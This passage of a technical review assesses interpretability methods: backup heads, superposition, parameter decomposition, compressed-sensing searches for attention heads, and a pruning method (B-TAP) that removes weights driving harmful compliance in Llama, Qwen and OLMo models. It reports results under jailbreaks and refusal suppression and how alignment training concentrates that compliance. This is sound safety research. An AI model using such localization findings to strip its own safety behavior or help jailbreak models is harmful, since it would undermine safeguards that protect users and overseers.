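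Self-repair may matter less in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that retrieve the correct name in indirect object identification from six Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text in the same order. They compared the models at the point where the removed heads had directly contributed 0.5 to the margin between the two names. The model with 410 million weights more than made up the loss, ending 0.05 above its original margin. The model with 12 billion weights still lost 0.38.

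Much of the difference came from heads that suppress whichever name the model is about to predict. This suppression eases when the name's signal weakens, and the smallest model has far more of it to release. The largest model still had backup heads, though. When Gupta and colleagues held them at their normal output, so that they couldn't respond, a similar removal did about 0.30 more damage. The backup response in that model involved 34 heads, compared with one in the 1-billion-weight model. A researcher running an ablation study on the smallest model could therefore conclude that the retrieval heads hardly matter, but would find them important in the same study of the largest. These results all come from templated sentences about who gave what to whom, so it's unclear whether refusal or harmful compliance would follow the same pattern.

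Redundancy also limits how much of a behavior a small circuit can explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, estimates that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behavior. It adds that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, partly because many behaviors have several redundant pathways.

### Sparse in which coordinates?

Even if effects did add up, a behavior might not be sparse in individual weights. For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs whose weight matrix W is the identity copies its input to its output. In this example, the activations are (1, 1) for a harmful request and (1, −1) for a benign one.

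Setting the top-left weight to zero turns the harmful output into (0, 1) and the benign output into (0, −1), which halves the squared length of each. Zeroing the other nonzero weight also halves both, so no choice of weights to prune weakens the harmful output without weakening the benign one equally.

Now remove the direction (1, 1) instead. This means subtracting a matrix whose four entries are all ½, which leaves

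½ −½
−½ ½

The harmful input now produces (0, 0), while the benign input still produces (1, −1). The edit is perfectly specific and has rank one, but it changes all four entries of the matrix. Removing the all-ones direction from a 4,096-by-4,096 identity matrix in the same way changes all 16.8 million entries by 1/4,096 each. A researcher looking for a few important weights would find none, even though a single direction completely controls the behavior.

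Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees makes the behavior sparse again, because the edit then zeroes one diagonal entry. Recovery theorems can apply to signals, such as photographs, that are sparse after a known change of coordinates. But in a language model, the researcher also has to discover the right coordinates.

Superposition makes it harder to remove one feature without damaging others. A feature is a property of the text that the network represents, such as "this is about chemistry". Most features are absent from most text, so a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This causes little interference as long as overlapping features rarely occur together. For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. But even an edit that removes exactly one feature's direction then takes away a quarter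 of the squared length of each of the other two.

### Splitting weights into learned parts

Parameter decomposition tries to learn suitable coordinates from the network itself. It splits the weights into parts that add up to the original weights, so that each input uses as few parts as possible. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) also requires each part to be simple, meaning it spans few matrices and has low rank. In the two-by-two example, the identity splits into one rank-one matrix for the direction (1, 1) and another for (1, −1), and the harmful input uses only the one for (1, 1).

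The earliest of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate which parts matter for an input. It then trains the most important parts to reproduce the model's output on their own. Stochastic parameter decomposition instead trains a small network to predict which parts matter for an input, and checks the predictions by removing random amounts of the others.

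In the newest version, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*) make this check stricter by also searching for the combination of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal does the most damage. This catches errors that removing all of those parts together would miss. For instance, if two parts cancel each other out, removing either one alone does damage even though removing both does not.

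Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They obtained about 10,000 active rank-one parts, and the model needed an average of 205 of them (2.1%) at each position in the text. In attention layers, a single part typically spanned several heads, which suggests heads are not always the right unit either.

The split is only approximate. Keeping only the parts marked as needed raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its pretraining. The decomposition held up fairly well under a short search for damaging removals but failed completely under a search eight times as long. Removing certain combinations of parts marked as unneeded can still wreck the output.

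Results on larger models are mixed. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested the method of Bushnaq and colleagues on one attention matrix of Qwen-3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model from Alibaba. They deleted the parts that seemed to affect a chosen feature most, and compared the effect on that feature with the effect on all the others. This was no more selective than deleting random parts. Their own method ties each weight part to a feature in the activations, and its deletions were 6.7 times as selective as random ones. Even then, the change in the target feature was only about 5% of the change in other features. These tests show some control over internal features, but not whether deleting the parts would stop a harmful behavior.

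### More than one right answer

Cao and colleagues use activations because a weight matrix alone doesn't determine how to divide it into parts. For example, the two-by-two identity is the sum of rank-one matrices for the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), but also of those for (1, 0) and (0, 1) or any other perpendicular pair, so only the inputs distinguish the direction (1, 1).

Different sets of weights can also compute exactly the same function. Swapping two neurons in an MLP, along with all their weights, doesn't change the output. As a result, a list of weight positions from one model is useless for a separately trained copy, even if the copy has learned the same mechanism. Rescaling weights can also leave the output unchanged. In the MLPs of Llama-type models, for example, doubling a neuron's up-projection weights and halving its outgoing weights has no effect on the output. It would change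 a ranking of weights by size, but not the effect of zeroing each weight.

Attention heads have a larger symmetry, which affects sparsity itself. A head's value matrix reduces each position's activations to, say, 128 numbers, and its output matrix expands them again. Multiplying the value matrix by any invertible 128-by-128 matrix and the output matrix by its inverse leaves the model's behavior unchanged. But zeroing a single entry of the original value matrix can correspond to changing 128 entries of the new one. The number of weights an edit changes therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent sets of weights training produced.

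Within one fixed set of weights, several small subsets may still pass the same test. The restricted isometry property rules this out in sparse recovery, but circuit searches have no comparable guarantee. If components A and B are interchangeable and the researcher wants the smallest set that still performs the task, {A} is as good as {B}. Chen and colleagues note that the connection one search method keeps depends on its search order, while another method's result depends on its random starting values. Marking either A or B as needed would also satisfy the criterion that Bushnaq and colleagues use.

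*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this problem affects most common interpretability tasks. It calls a task identifiable if exactly one candidate explanation has the lowest error on the chosen tests. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't always help, since two equally small ones can be mirror images of each other. The paper recommends adding tests that distinguish the candidates and, if several remain, reporting all of them instead of an arbitrary one.

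The choice among candidate circuits can matter. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the different circuits it obtained for a behavior were not functionally interchangeable. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examined faithfulness scores, which measure how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output when the researcher replaces the activations outside it. The scores sometimes ranked the worse of two equal-sized circuits higher. In one group of candidates, the error rate was 24.4% when the replacement activations came from other inputs and 46.2%, little better than chance, when they were averages.

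### What a gradient score measures

Studies of individual weights usually rely on gradients rather than random ablations, because there are too many weights to test that way. The gradient measures how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. Multiplying this slope by the weight's value estimates how zeroing the weight would affect the loss. One backward pass computes the slopes for all the weights.

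This procedure and sparse recovery both produce a short list of important entries. However, the recovery theorems do not apply to gradient scores, because a gradient calculation already gives a separate number for every weight, so there is nothing to reconstruct from combined measurements. It is an open question whether the slope at a weight's current value predicts the effect of setting that weight to zero. Using more prompts makes the average slope more precise but does not answer this question.

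Suppose the probability of a harmful answer depends on one weight w as 1/(1 + e⁻⁵ʷ), and w is currently 1. The probability is 0.993, and the curve is almost flat there. Linear extrapolation from the slope at that point gives a drop of 0.033 when the weight is set to zero. The actual drop is 0.493, about 15 times as much.

Backups are an even bigger problem for gradient scores. In the example with A and B, let a and b be the fractions of A and B that a researcher has removed, so the behavior is again 1 − ab. When both components are intact, the slope with respect to each is zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient methods based on ordinary ablation miss every connection in such a group, while slower search methods usually find one. They then added the restoring test to each method and compared how much damage removing the resulting circuits caused. The improvement was largest for the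 gradient method.

Unlike iterative hard thresholding, which repeats its step many times, a single round of gradient-based selection can't correct earlier choices. The evidence for a set of weights chosen by gradient has to come from deleting the set and observing the effect. Failing to find such a set is weak evidence that none exists because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant changes in a network that no efficient method can find.

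## Attention heads found by compressed sensing

Models have few enough attention heads that researchers can switch them off and measure the effect instead of relying on gradients. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) did this for single predictions, using linear regression to estimate each network component's contribution. Bair and colleagues look for the heads that a whole skill depends on, such as solving math problems, and use the Lasso so that they can run fewer experiments.

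### How the search works

Along with additivity, Bair and colleagues assume sparsity, meaning that only a few heads contribute much to any one task. Their search has five steps:

1. Choose a task and a sample of about 100 test questions.
2. Draw up the measurement matrix A, in which each row marks the heads to switch off in one run.
3. For each row, set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero and record the model's accuracy on the sample.
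4. Fit a Lasso, whose coefficients estimate the heads' separate effects on accuracy.
5. Take the five heads with the most negative coefficients, switch them off together, and test the model on the full task and on unrelated ones.

Bair and colleagues fill in the matrix with a stratified design, in which every head is switched off in about the same number of runs. They prefer this to the simplest method, switching off each head at random with a fixed probability, because that leaves some heads off in many runs and others in few or none. For math problems in Llama-3.1-8B, they used 100 runs with 2% of the 1,024 heads off in each, or about 20 heads per run, so each head was off in only two runs.

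Suppose accuracy drops sharply in two of the runs. If one head is off in both, a single nonzero coefficient explains both drops, so the Lasso favors that head over the roughly 40 that are off in just one of them. But another head may be off in the same two runs, and then nothing in the data distinguishes the two heads. If heads are assigned to runs at random, any given head has about a 19% chance of sharing both its runs with another head. Even heads that share just one run have columns with an inner product of 0.5 after scaling, which is above the 0.414 limit in Candès's theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that this search finds the right heads, and Bair and colleagues cite the theory only as informal motivation, so the evidence has to come from step 5.

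### What happens without the five heads

Bair and colleagues tested six Llama and Qwen models. They used GSM8K (grade-school word problems) for math and MBPP (short Python exercises) for coding, and wrote their own prompts for rhyming and profanity. The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points, when five heads are removed. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three random seeds.

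| Model | Math | Coding | Rhyming | Profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −11.7 ± 3.8 | −18.3 ± 4.5 | −80.0 ± 6.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −40.8 ± 6.5 | −10.4 ± 5.9 | −20.1 ± 16.3 | −36.0 ± 16.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −22.8 ± 6.9 | −6.9 ± 1.1 | −32.7 ± 7.7 | −73.0 ± 25.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | −23.3 ± 4.7 | −36.0 ± 0.0 | −30.1 ± 10.7 | −32.6 ± 30.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −60.5 ± 4.4 | −34.9 ± 4.1 | −27.7 ± 10.3 | −61.2 ± 29.7 |
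| Qwen-2.5-3B | −31.7 ± 9.2 | −49.0 ± 4.3 | −17.4 ± 1.3 | −21.8 ± 7.2 |

Removing the math heads reduced math accuracy from 78.5% to about 38% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 82.6% to 22% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The average score on four general tests fell by 1.3 points or less in every model. Setting a head's output to zero has the same effect as deleting its output matrix, so removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B is equivalent to deleting about 2.6 million weights, or 0.03% of the total.

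Control experiments on this model support the result. Removing five random heads lowered the math score by only 6 points. Replacing the math heads' outputs with their averages, instead of zeros, still lowered it by 36 points, so most of the damage doesn't come from zero being an unnatural value. Removing the math heads also lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points. In the smallest Llama model, however, removing the GSM8K heads lowered the GSM8K score by 23 points but the arithmetic score by only 2. Those heads may help with something else that word problems require, such as understanding the text or laying out a solution.

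Some of the heads are less specific than the averages suggest. Removing the coding heads of Qwen-2.5-7B lowered the general average by 3.7 points, but the score on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, fell by 9 points. All four general tests are multiple choice, so they could miss damage to the model's ability to write longer text, which the math and coding tasks require.

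Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localize skills more strongly. The math results for Llama fit this conclusion only when the loss of accuracy is measured in percentage points. As a share of original accuracy, the loss fell with model size, from 69% in the smallest model to 62% in the middle one and 52% in the largest. However, five heads are also twice as large a share of the smallest model as of the largest.

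Profanity is the only unwanted behavior of the four, and its test is the weakest. The test consists of 12 prompts that ask for swear words, for example to help a new learner of English avoid them. Six of these prompts were also used to find the heads. The score is the number of profanities in the replies relative to the intact model, so a refusal, a reply with asterisks or a garbled reply would lower it. In Llama-3.1-8B, every search method Bair and colleagues tried ranked head 2 of layer 11 first (counting from zero), and removing that head alone lowered the score by 82 points. Results were less consistent in the two larger Qwen models, where the standard deviation was about 30 points, so how much profanity remains depends heavily on the random seed.

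### How well the search finds the right heads

The main alternative is greedy search, which switches off each head in turn, keeps off the one whose removal lowers the score most, and repeats until five are off. For 1,024 heads, that takes 5,120 evaluations of the model, compared with 100 to 400 for compressed sensing. With 100 evaluations, the stratified search found heads whose removal lowered the math score by 48 points, compared with 55 for greedy search. The gap was wider on rhyming, where the stratified search lowered the score by 35 points and greedy search by 59. Testing each head once and taking the top five takes 1,024 evaluations and did about as well as the stratified search on math.

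The method reduces the number of runs by less than these counts suggest. Researchers have to choose how many runs to use and what share of heads to switch off, and Bair and colleagues recommend trying several combinations and keeping the one whose heads do the most damage when switched off. Separate searches for the nine combinations they suggest would take 1,800 runs, more than testing every head once. The reported counts seem to include only the search that was kept.

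Bair and colleagues also checked whether the search finds the same math heads as testing each head once. It recovered 33% of the top five heads with 100 runs, 40% with 200 and 53% with 300. Part of the mismatch comes from the comparison list, since even greedy search finds only three of its five heads. Most of the five have small effects, so their ranking is largely noise.

Removing head 21 of layer 16 and head 13 of layer 15 lowers the math score by 35 points. Yet the share of these two heads that the search recovered was only 0.5 with 100 runs and 0.67 with 300. The search can cause a large drop in accuracy without finding every important head, so its success at disabling math is not evidence of support recovery.

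Other researchers have identified the same two heads with different methods, but they did not repeat the search. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division in the closely related Llama-3-8B, as long as all the MLPs are kept, while multiplication needs 20. Bair and colleagues note that this work also identified the same two heads, which attend to the first and second number in a problem.

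Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied problems with three numbers, such as 42 + 20 − 15, in Llama-3-8B. They altered the model so that the numbers could reach the final position, where the answer appears, only through layers 15 and 16. Then they removed the 64 heads in those layers one by one, starting with the least important. Accuracy on addition problems was still 95.5% after they had removed 59 heads. Removing the last five reduced it to 0.5%, including a drop from 64.5% to 8.5% when they removed head 13 of layer 15.

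These results suggest that so few heads can be necessary because they carry the numbers to the place where the model calculates, and the calculation has no input without them. However, these heads are not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept the task heads and switched off most others, performance was poor, and the altered model in *All for One* solved almost no word problems. In a summary for general readers, Bair and colleagues write that five heads "can be responsible for a model's ability to do math", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

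An unusual attention pattern is a less reliable guide to which heads matter than a measured effect. *Thought Anchors* (2025) selected 128 of a model's 1,920 heads by how they attend to earlier sentences, and removing them did not significantly change the model's accuracy on math problems.

### Heads that many tasks depend on

The search ranks heads by how much removing them harms one task, so a head that the whole model relies on also ranks high. Bair and colleagues found such "universal heads" in five of the six models, always in the first two layers, and excluded them from the task lists. This filtering is part of the reason the losses on general tests are small.

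Removing head 29 of layer 1 from Llama-3.1-8B reduced the math and coding scores to nearly zero and lowered the general average by 38 points. The model repeated a single sentence on math problems and answered every MBPP exercise with the same function for testing prime numbers. Profanity and rhyming hardly changed, so the head isn't strictly "universal". *First Attentions Last* (2025) reports a similar dependence on early attention. In Llama-2-7B, removing the first attention layer did up to 7.9 times as much damage as removing a later one.

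The distinction between universal and task-specific heads is not always clear. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which had the largest drop in math, four of the five listed math heads are in the first two layers, and one of them is also on the rhyming list.

### Hazardous knowledge

Bair and colleagues also applied the search to WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top five heads lowered accuracy by 0.5 points in biology, 3.2 in chemistry and 2.6 in cybersecurity. Removing the biology heads lowered performance on the general tests by 1.0 point, more than it did on biology. None of the search methods, including greedy search, produced a large drop.

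This is evidence that no small set of heads controls hazardous knowledge in this model, at least none that these searches can find. It doesn't show that the knowledge is diffuse, because facts may be stored mainly in the MLPs, which the searches don't alter. *Capability Localization* makes a similar distinction between facts and skills. It found that individual pieces of knowledge could not be localized, but that what a set of examples has in common potentially could be.

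In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smaller Llama models, removing a single head in the first layer lowered the WMDP biology score from 64.5% to 23%, about what guessing among four answers would give. It also lowered the score on MMLU, a collection of ordinary exam questions, from 60.4% to 24%, while scores on math word problems and coding fell by only about a point. From WMDP alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model had simply lost its hazardous knowledge. Removing a single head from the 1-billion-weight model had a similar effect.

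Bair and colleagues call these "knowledge-based multiple-choice" heads. That description may be too broad, because removing them did not lower the score on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. One possible reason is that models are usually scored on the letter of the answer in MMLU and WMDP, but on its text in ARC-Challenge. A model without these heads may still be able to write out the hazardous information, even if it can no longer pick the right option.

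Bair and colleagues found no such heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, but *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) found a few in a stripped-down version of it. Disabling them cut the stripped-down model's MMLU accuracy to chance but left its scores on tests of factual knowledge intact. The full model may have backups that the stripped-down one lacks.

### When heads depend on each other

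The stratified search would probably miss backup heads. With 2% of heads turned off in each of 100 runs, any two particular heads are both off in 0.04 runs on average, so the search will almost never measure the drop from losing both.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) estimates such interactions along with the separate effects. It switches off random subsets of the heads under study, half of them on average, and fits a series of small decision trees to the results, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A tree that splits first on head A and then on head B can represent an effect that depends on both. The method converts the trees into a list of effects for single heads, pairs and larger groups, and keeps the largest effects. It works best when the smaller groups within an important group also have effects of their own. Backups meet this condition because each has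 a clear separate effect when half the heads are off.

Butler and colleagues tested the method on history questions in Llama-3.1-8B, using three blocks of three layers. Each block has 96 heads, and they ran 5,000 random subsets per block. They aimed to remove as many heads as possible while preserving accuracy. On held-out questions, the models they pruned this way scored higher than those pruned with the Lasso. Interactions between heads, especially those in the same layer, explained more of the results in later layers, so additivity is a worse approximation there.

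Bair and colleagues compared their search with ProxySPEX on math. Switching off the heads that ProxySPEX found with 500 runs lowered the GSM8K score by 41.9 points, and switching off those that their own search found with 300 runs lowered it by 41.1. They conclude that modeling interactions is unnecessary for their purpose. But they gave ProxySPEX a tenth of its original number of runs and applied it only to layers 14 to 16, which contain the two known math heads. The comparison shows that the Lasso is adequate when a couple of heads have large separate effects, but it doesn't show how the methods compare on a skill with backup heads.

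*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) adjusts all the heads at once. It multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (on), and trains the gates so that a Llama model still does a task well with as few heads on as possible. Different random starts led to different sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, with little overlap. The same head could help or hinder depending on which others were on, whereas the Lasso assigns each head one fixed effect. On math, about 53% of heads counted as helpful, so most of the heads that contribute to math are not on the list of five, though those five could still be necessary.

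Two skills may not be separable even when their lists of important heads barely overlap. In the vision-language models that *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) examined, removing the heads most important for locating objects also sharply reduced accuracy on questions about spatial relations, although the two tasks shared few important heads.

*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, looks for heads whose removal improves a skill. The researchers test the removal of each head alone instead of using the Lasso. They then take the ten heads whose removal helps most, try all 175 combinations of one to three of them, and check the best combination on new questions. Removing the chosen heads raised arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5% in SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, and coding accuracy from 47.8% to 53.0%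 in Llama-3.2-3B. Most other gains were between 1 and 3 points. Because the first stage tests heads one at a time, this search would also miss heads whose removal helps only in combination.

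## Pruning the weights behind harmful compliance

While the searches for attention heads rely on random ablations, Orgad and colleagues use gradients to choose a small set of individual weights. They then set all these weights to zero and measure how well the model still answers harmful requests. They call the procedure Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP).

Their paper has changed a good deal since April 2026. The machine learning conference ICML still lists the earlier version, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. Its abstract described a "compact" set of weights and used this finding to explain why fine-tuning on one harmful subject can make a model misbehave on others. The current version describes the set as sparse and the mechanism as only partly shared between types of harm, rather than unified. It also treats the broader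 misbehavior as a distinct problem.

### A signed score for each weight

The importance score of a weight *w* is

I = w · ∂L/∂w

where L is the model's loss on a harmful answer and ∂L/∂w is its slope with respect to *w*. Suppose *w* is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, so the score is −0.1. Setting *w* to zero lowers it by 0.5, and moving down by 0.5 on a slope of −0.2 raises the loss by about 0.1. The harmful answer then becomes about 10% less probable, so this weight was helping to produce it.

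If the slope were +0.2, the score would be +0.1, and zeroing the weight would lower the loss instead. SNIP, the older pruning criterion that Orgad and colleagues adapt, takes the absolute value of the score, so it would rank the weight the same in both cases. Their version keeps the sign and considers only weights with negative scores for pruning.

They average the scores over 412 harmful requests from AdvBench, paired with answers the model wrote with refusal suppressed. A weight that scores −0.10 on one answer and +0.08 on another averages −0.01 across the two. The ranking therefore favors weights that help produce many harmful answers over those that matter for a few.

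The score is only a linear estimate of each weight's individual effect, so it is useful for choosing candidate weights, but showing that they matter requires deleting them.

### Subtracting what benign tasks need

Many of the top candidates also matter for ordinary answers. To protect those abilities, Orgad and colleagues compute a second list from 412 harmless instructions and answers in a dataset called Alpaca. For this list they ignore the sign, because they want to protect any weight with a large effect in either direction. They then prune the difference between the two lists:

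pruned set = (top *q* of weights for harmful answers) − (top *p* of weights for benign tasks)

In a model with a million weights, the settings chosen for Llama-3.1-8B (*q* = 0.004% and *p* = 0.07%) would put 40 weights on the harmful list and 700 on the benign list. If 30 weights are on both lists, the method prunes the other 10 on the harmful list, which is 0.001% of the model.

An overlap that large is realistic. Orgad and colleagues report pruning roughly 0.0005–0.001% of each model's weights. If that range holds for Llama, about three quarters or more of its harmful list must also be on the benign list. If the lists were unrelated, they would share less than one in a thousand of their weights. So in this model, most of the weights that matter most for harmful answers also matter for ordinary ones, and the "distinct mechanism" of the paper's title consists of the weights that remain after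 the subtraction. The overlap is smaller in Qwen2.5-14B, where *q* is 0.001% and the subtraction removed at most about half of the candidates.

The researchers try many values of *p* and *q* for each model. They keep the pair with the best accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, among those that bring harmfulness below a fixed threshold on 100 further AdvBench requests.

### How much harmful compliance remains

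The main experiments use the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Pruning removes between 40,000 and 80,000 weights from Llama and at most about 230,000 from Qwen2.5-32B. Orgad and colleagues measure harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automatic classifier that scores each response from 0 to 1. Refusals and harmless answers score 0. A high score requires specific information relevant to the request, so a response that agrees to help but offers nothing useful scores low.

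Under a jailbreak that leaves the model able to refuse, pruning lowered Llama's average score on AdvBench from 0.55 to 0.04 and Qwen2.5-14B's from 0.17 to zero. But the models also refused more often. When asked directly, Llama refused 85% of harmful requests before pruning and 99% after.

Tests with refusal suppressed are more informative. The table gives scores for AdvBench, which also supplied the requests used to find the weights, and for HEx-PHI, a separate collection. The AdvBench scores after pruning are the best among settings that lowered TriviaQA accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

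| Model | AdvBench, before pruning | AdvBench, after | HEx-PHI, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

Pruning almost eliminates harmful compliance on requests similar to those used to find the weights, but the effect is weaker on new requests. On HEx-PHI, it removes about half of Llama's measured harmfulness, from an unpruned score of 0.67. The largest model still scores 0.46 after pruning, so it still gives many usable answers to harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues describe the reduction as sharp for every model, which fits the AdvBench results better than the HEx-PHI results.

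When refusal is suppressed, the pruned models often respond to harmful requests with incoherent text, such as a looping sentence or a single repeated letter, rather than a refusal. This suggests that pruning damages the models' ability to write an answer as well as changing whether they attempt one.

The researchers also tried four other kinds of jailbreak that don't change the weights, but not every kind on every model. Pruning reduced the scores by between 44% and more than 99%. The smallest reduction was for Llama, whose score under one attack fell from 0.43 to 0.24. At an intermediate strength of the same attack, however, the pruned model scored slightly higher than the original (0.25 against 0.22).

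Pruning slightly weakened the models' other abilities. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5-14B. Average scores on several tests of reasoning and language understanding fell from 63% to 58% and from 66% to 62%, respectively. Both models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. Across the broader set of benchmarks, which includes math and coding, instruction following declined most, partly because the pruned models refuse some harmless requests.

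### Different kinds of harm share weights

Orgad and colleagues tested whether complying with different categories of harmful requests depends on different weights. The categories were malware, hate speech, physical harm, privacy violation and adult content. They selected weights using requests from one category, pruned those weights, and tested the model on another category. Before each test, they removed any request that belonged to both categories. When testing transfer from malware to privacy violation, for example, they excluded requests for malware that steals personal data.

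With refusal suppressed, pruning for one harm category substantially reduced harmful answers in almost all of the others. The lists of pruned weights also overlapped, as measured by the Jaccard index (the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one). In each of the three models, the overlap was consistently higher between two harm categories than between a harm category and TriviaQA, where it was close to zero.

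The near-zero overlap with TriviaQA may come partly from the method. If both lists exclude the weights that matter most for Alpaca, that removes many of the weights they would have shared. But the lists for two kinds of harm went through the same subtraction and still overlap, so the contrast between the two comparisons is real evidence.

The shared weights might encode a general concept of harm, or they might serve some step common to most harmful answers, such as continuing in a cooperative tone once the subject has become dangerous. Either would produce the same transfer, and the experiments do not distinguish between them. The paper's current wording, "components shared across harm types", fits both.

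### Does it matter which weights go?

As a control, Orgad and colleagues pruned random weights, taking the same number from each weight matrix and closely matching the sizes of the original set. Across three random draws, this did not noticeably change harmfulness or the benchmark scores. This rules out the amount of pruning as the explanation, but it is an easy test to pass because most individual weights in a large model make almost no difference.

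A harder test keeps the top *q* weights for harmful answers and prunes the next *q* in the ranking. Pruning these next-ranked weights reduced harmful compliance, but less than pruning the top ones. The gap was large in the two Qwen models, especially with refusal suppressed, but modest in Llama, where pruning the next-ranked weights also hurt instruction following more.

So the ranking is informative, but there is no sharp line between weights that matter for harmful answers and weights that don't. Pruning one small set works, and pruning the next set in the ranking partly works, so the method has not recovered a support in the sparse recovery sense. The percentage pruned therefore depends on where the researchers chose to stop.

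The third control tests whether the method can isolate any ability it is applied to. Orgad and colleagues applied it to factual knowledge, using the models' own answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions in place of the harmful answers, and again tried many settings. In all three models, factual accuracy and harmful compliance fell together, roughly in proportion, and no setting removed factual knowledge alone.

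This shows that B-TAP doesn't make everything look separable, but the comparison between facts and harmful compliance is uneven. A harmful answer needs facts, whereas answering a trivia question doesn't require willingness to help with a crime. StrongREJECT also gives higher scores to specific information, so a model that has lost its facts should score lower on harmfulness however its weights are organized. A fairer comparison would measure the damage to an ability that needs few facts, such as grammar or arithmetic.

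### When harmful compliance becomes separable

How separable a behavior looks depends on how many weights one prunes, so Orgad and colleagues vary *p* and *q* and record harmfulness and TriviaQA accuracy for each setting. If the behavior is separable, some settings sharply reduce harmfulness with little loss of accuracy, rather than lowering both together. They summarize the results as the largest reduction in harmfulness within a utility budget, where a budget of 0.05 allows accuracy to fall by at most 5 percentage points.

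Pruning reduced harmfulness much more in the aligned version of Llama-3.1-8B than in the base model, which has only been through pretraining. Under a jailbreak that leaves refusal possible, and with a budget of 0.05, harmfulness fell by 92.2% in the aligned model, from a StrongREJECT score of 0.58 to about 0.05, and by 47.5% in the base model, from 0.66 to about 0.35.

The Qwen models don't show this pattern. On the same measure, the reduction was 93.5% in the base version of Qwen2.5-14B and 96.3% in the aligned version, compared with 93.4% and 94.0% for the 32-billion-weight model. Orgad and colleagues explain this by noting that the base Qwen models already refuse or give a warning in response to 40–48% of the harmful requests, which suggests that their pretraining data included examples of safe behavior. That is plausible, but it means these two pairs provide little direct evidence of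 a change during alignment.

Better evidence comes from OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers have published a copy from each stage of training. OLMo first goes through pretraining and two further stages on general text. It then learns from example answers (supervised tuning), learns to favor the better of two answers (preference training), and finally goes through reinforcement learning. The table shows the reduction in harmfulness within a budget of 0.10. The researchers ran the refusal-suppressed test only on the last three stages.

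| Training stage | Refusal possible | Refusal suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | – |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | – |
| Long-context training | 77.6% | – |
| Supervised tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference training | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised tuning, pruning appears to work well as long as the model can refuse. Suppressing refusal removes more than half of the effect, so pruning at this stage mostly strengthens refusal. After preference training, almost all of the effect remains when refusal is suppressed. The jump is smaller but still clear with the tighter budget of 0.05, where the three figures are 38.5%, 83.1% and 72.8%.

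Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, resembles OLMo after supervised tuning. Within a budget of 0.10, pruning reduced its harmfulness by 90.4% when it could refuse and by 39.7% when refusal was suppressed. Orgad and colleagues conclude that separation develops in two steps. The model first learns to refuse, and further alignment training then concentrates the production of harmful answers in fewer, more separable weights, a result they call "mechanistic compression".

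A base model has no particular tendency to avoid harmful subjects, so it can write about them using the same weights it uses for anything else. Alignment training discourages harmful answers, so a model that still gives one may have to rely on weights that counteract this effect, which a benign answer wouldn't need. If so, training could be adding an obstacle that only a few weights help to overcome, rather than moving an existing mechanism into fewer weights. The pruning results fit both explanations.

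Orgad and colleagues also caution that they did not control the training, so they can't separate the effect of alignment from that of additional training in general. This limitation is serious because each OLMo stage differs from the one before in its data, training method and total amount of training, and there is only one sequence of checkpoints. For base models, the researchers also had to use a different method to collect the harmful answers used for scoring. Their results come from AdvBench, where pruning works better than it does on new requests.

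They report a correlation of 0.66 between the increase in refusals after pruning and the reduction in harmfulness. But the correlation treats several budgets for the same model as separate data points, so it rests on fewer independent cases than it seems to. Two facts support their explanation. The jump coincides with preference training, and reinforcement learning, which does not train refusal further in OLMo's case, adds little. A proper test would run preference training twice from the same checkpoint, once with the examples about harmful requests and once without.

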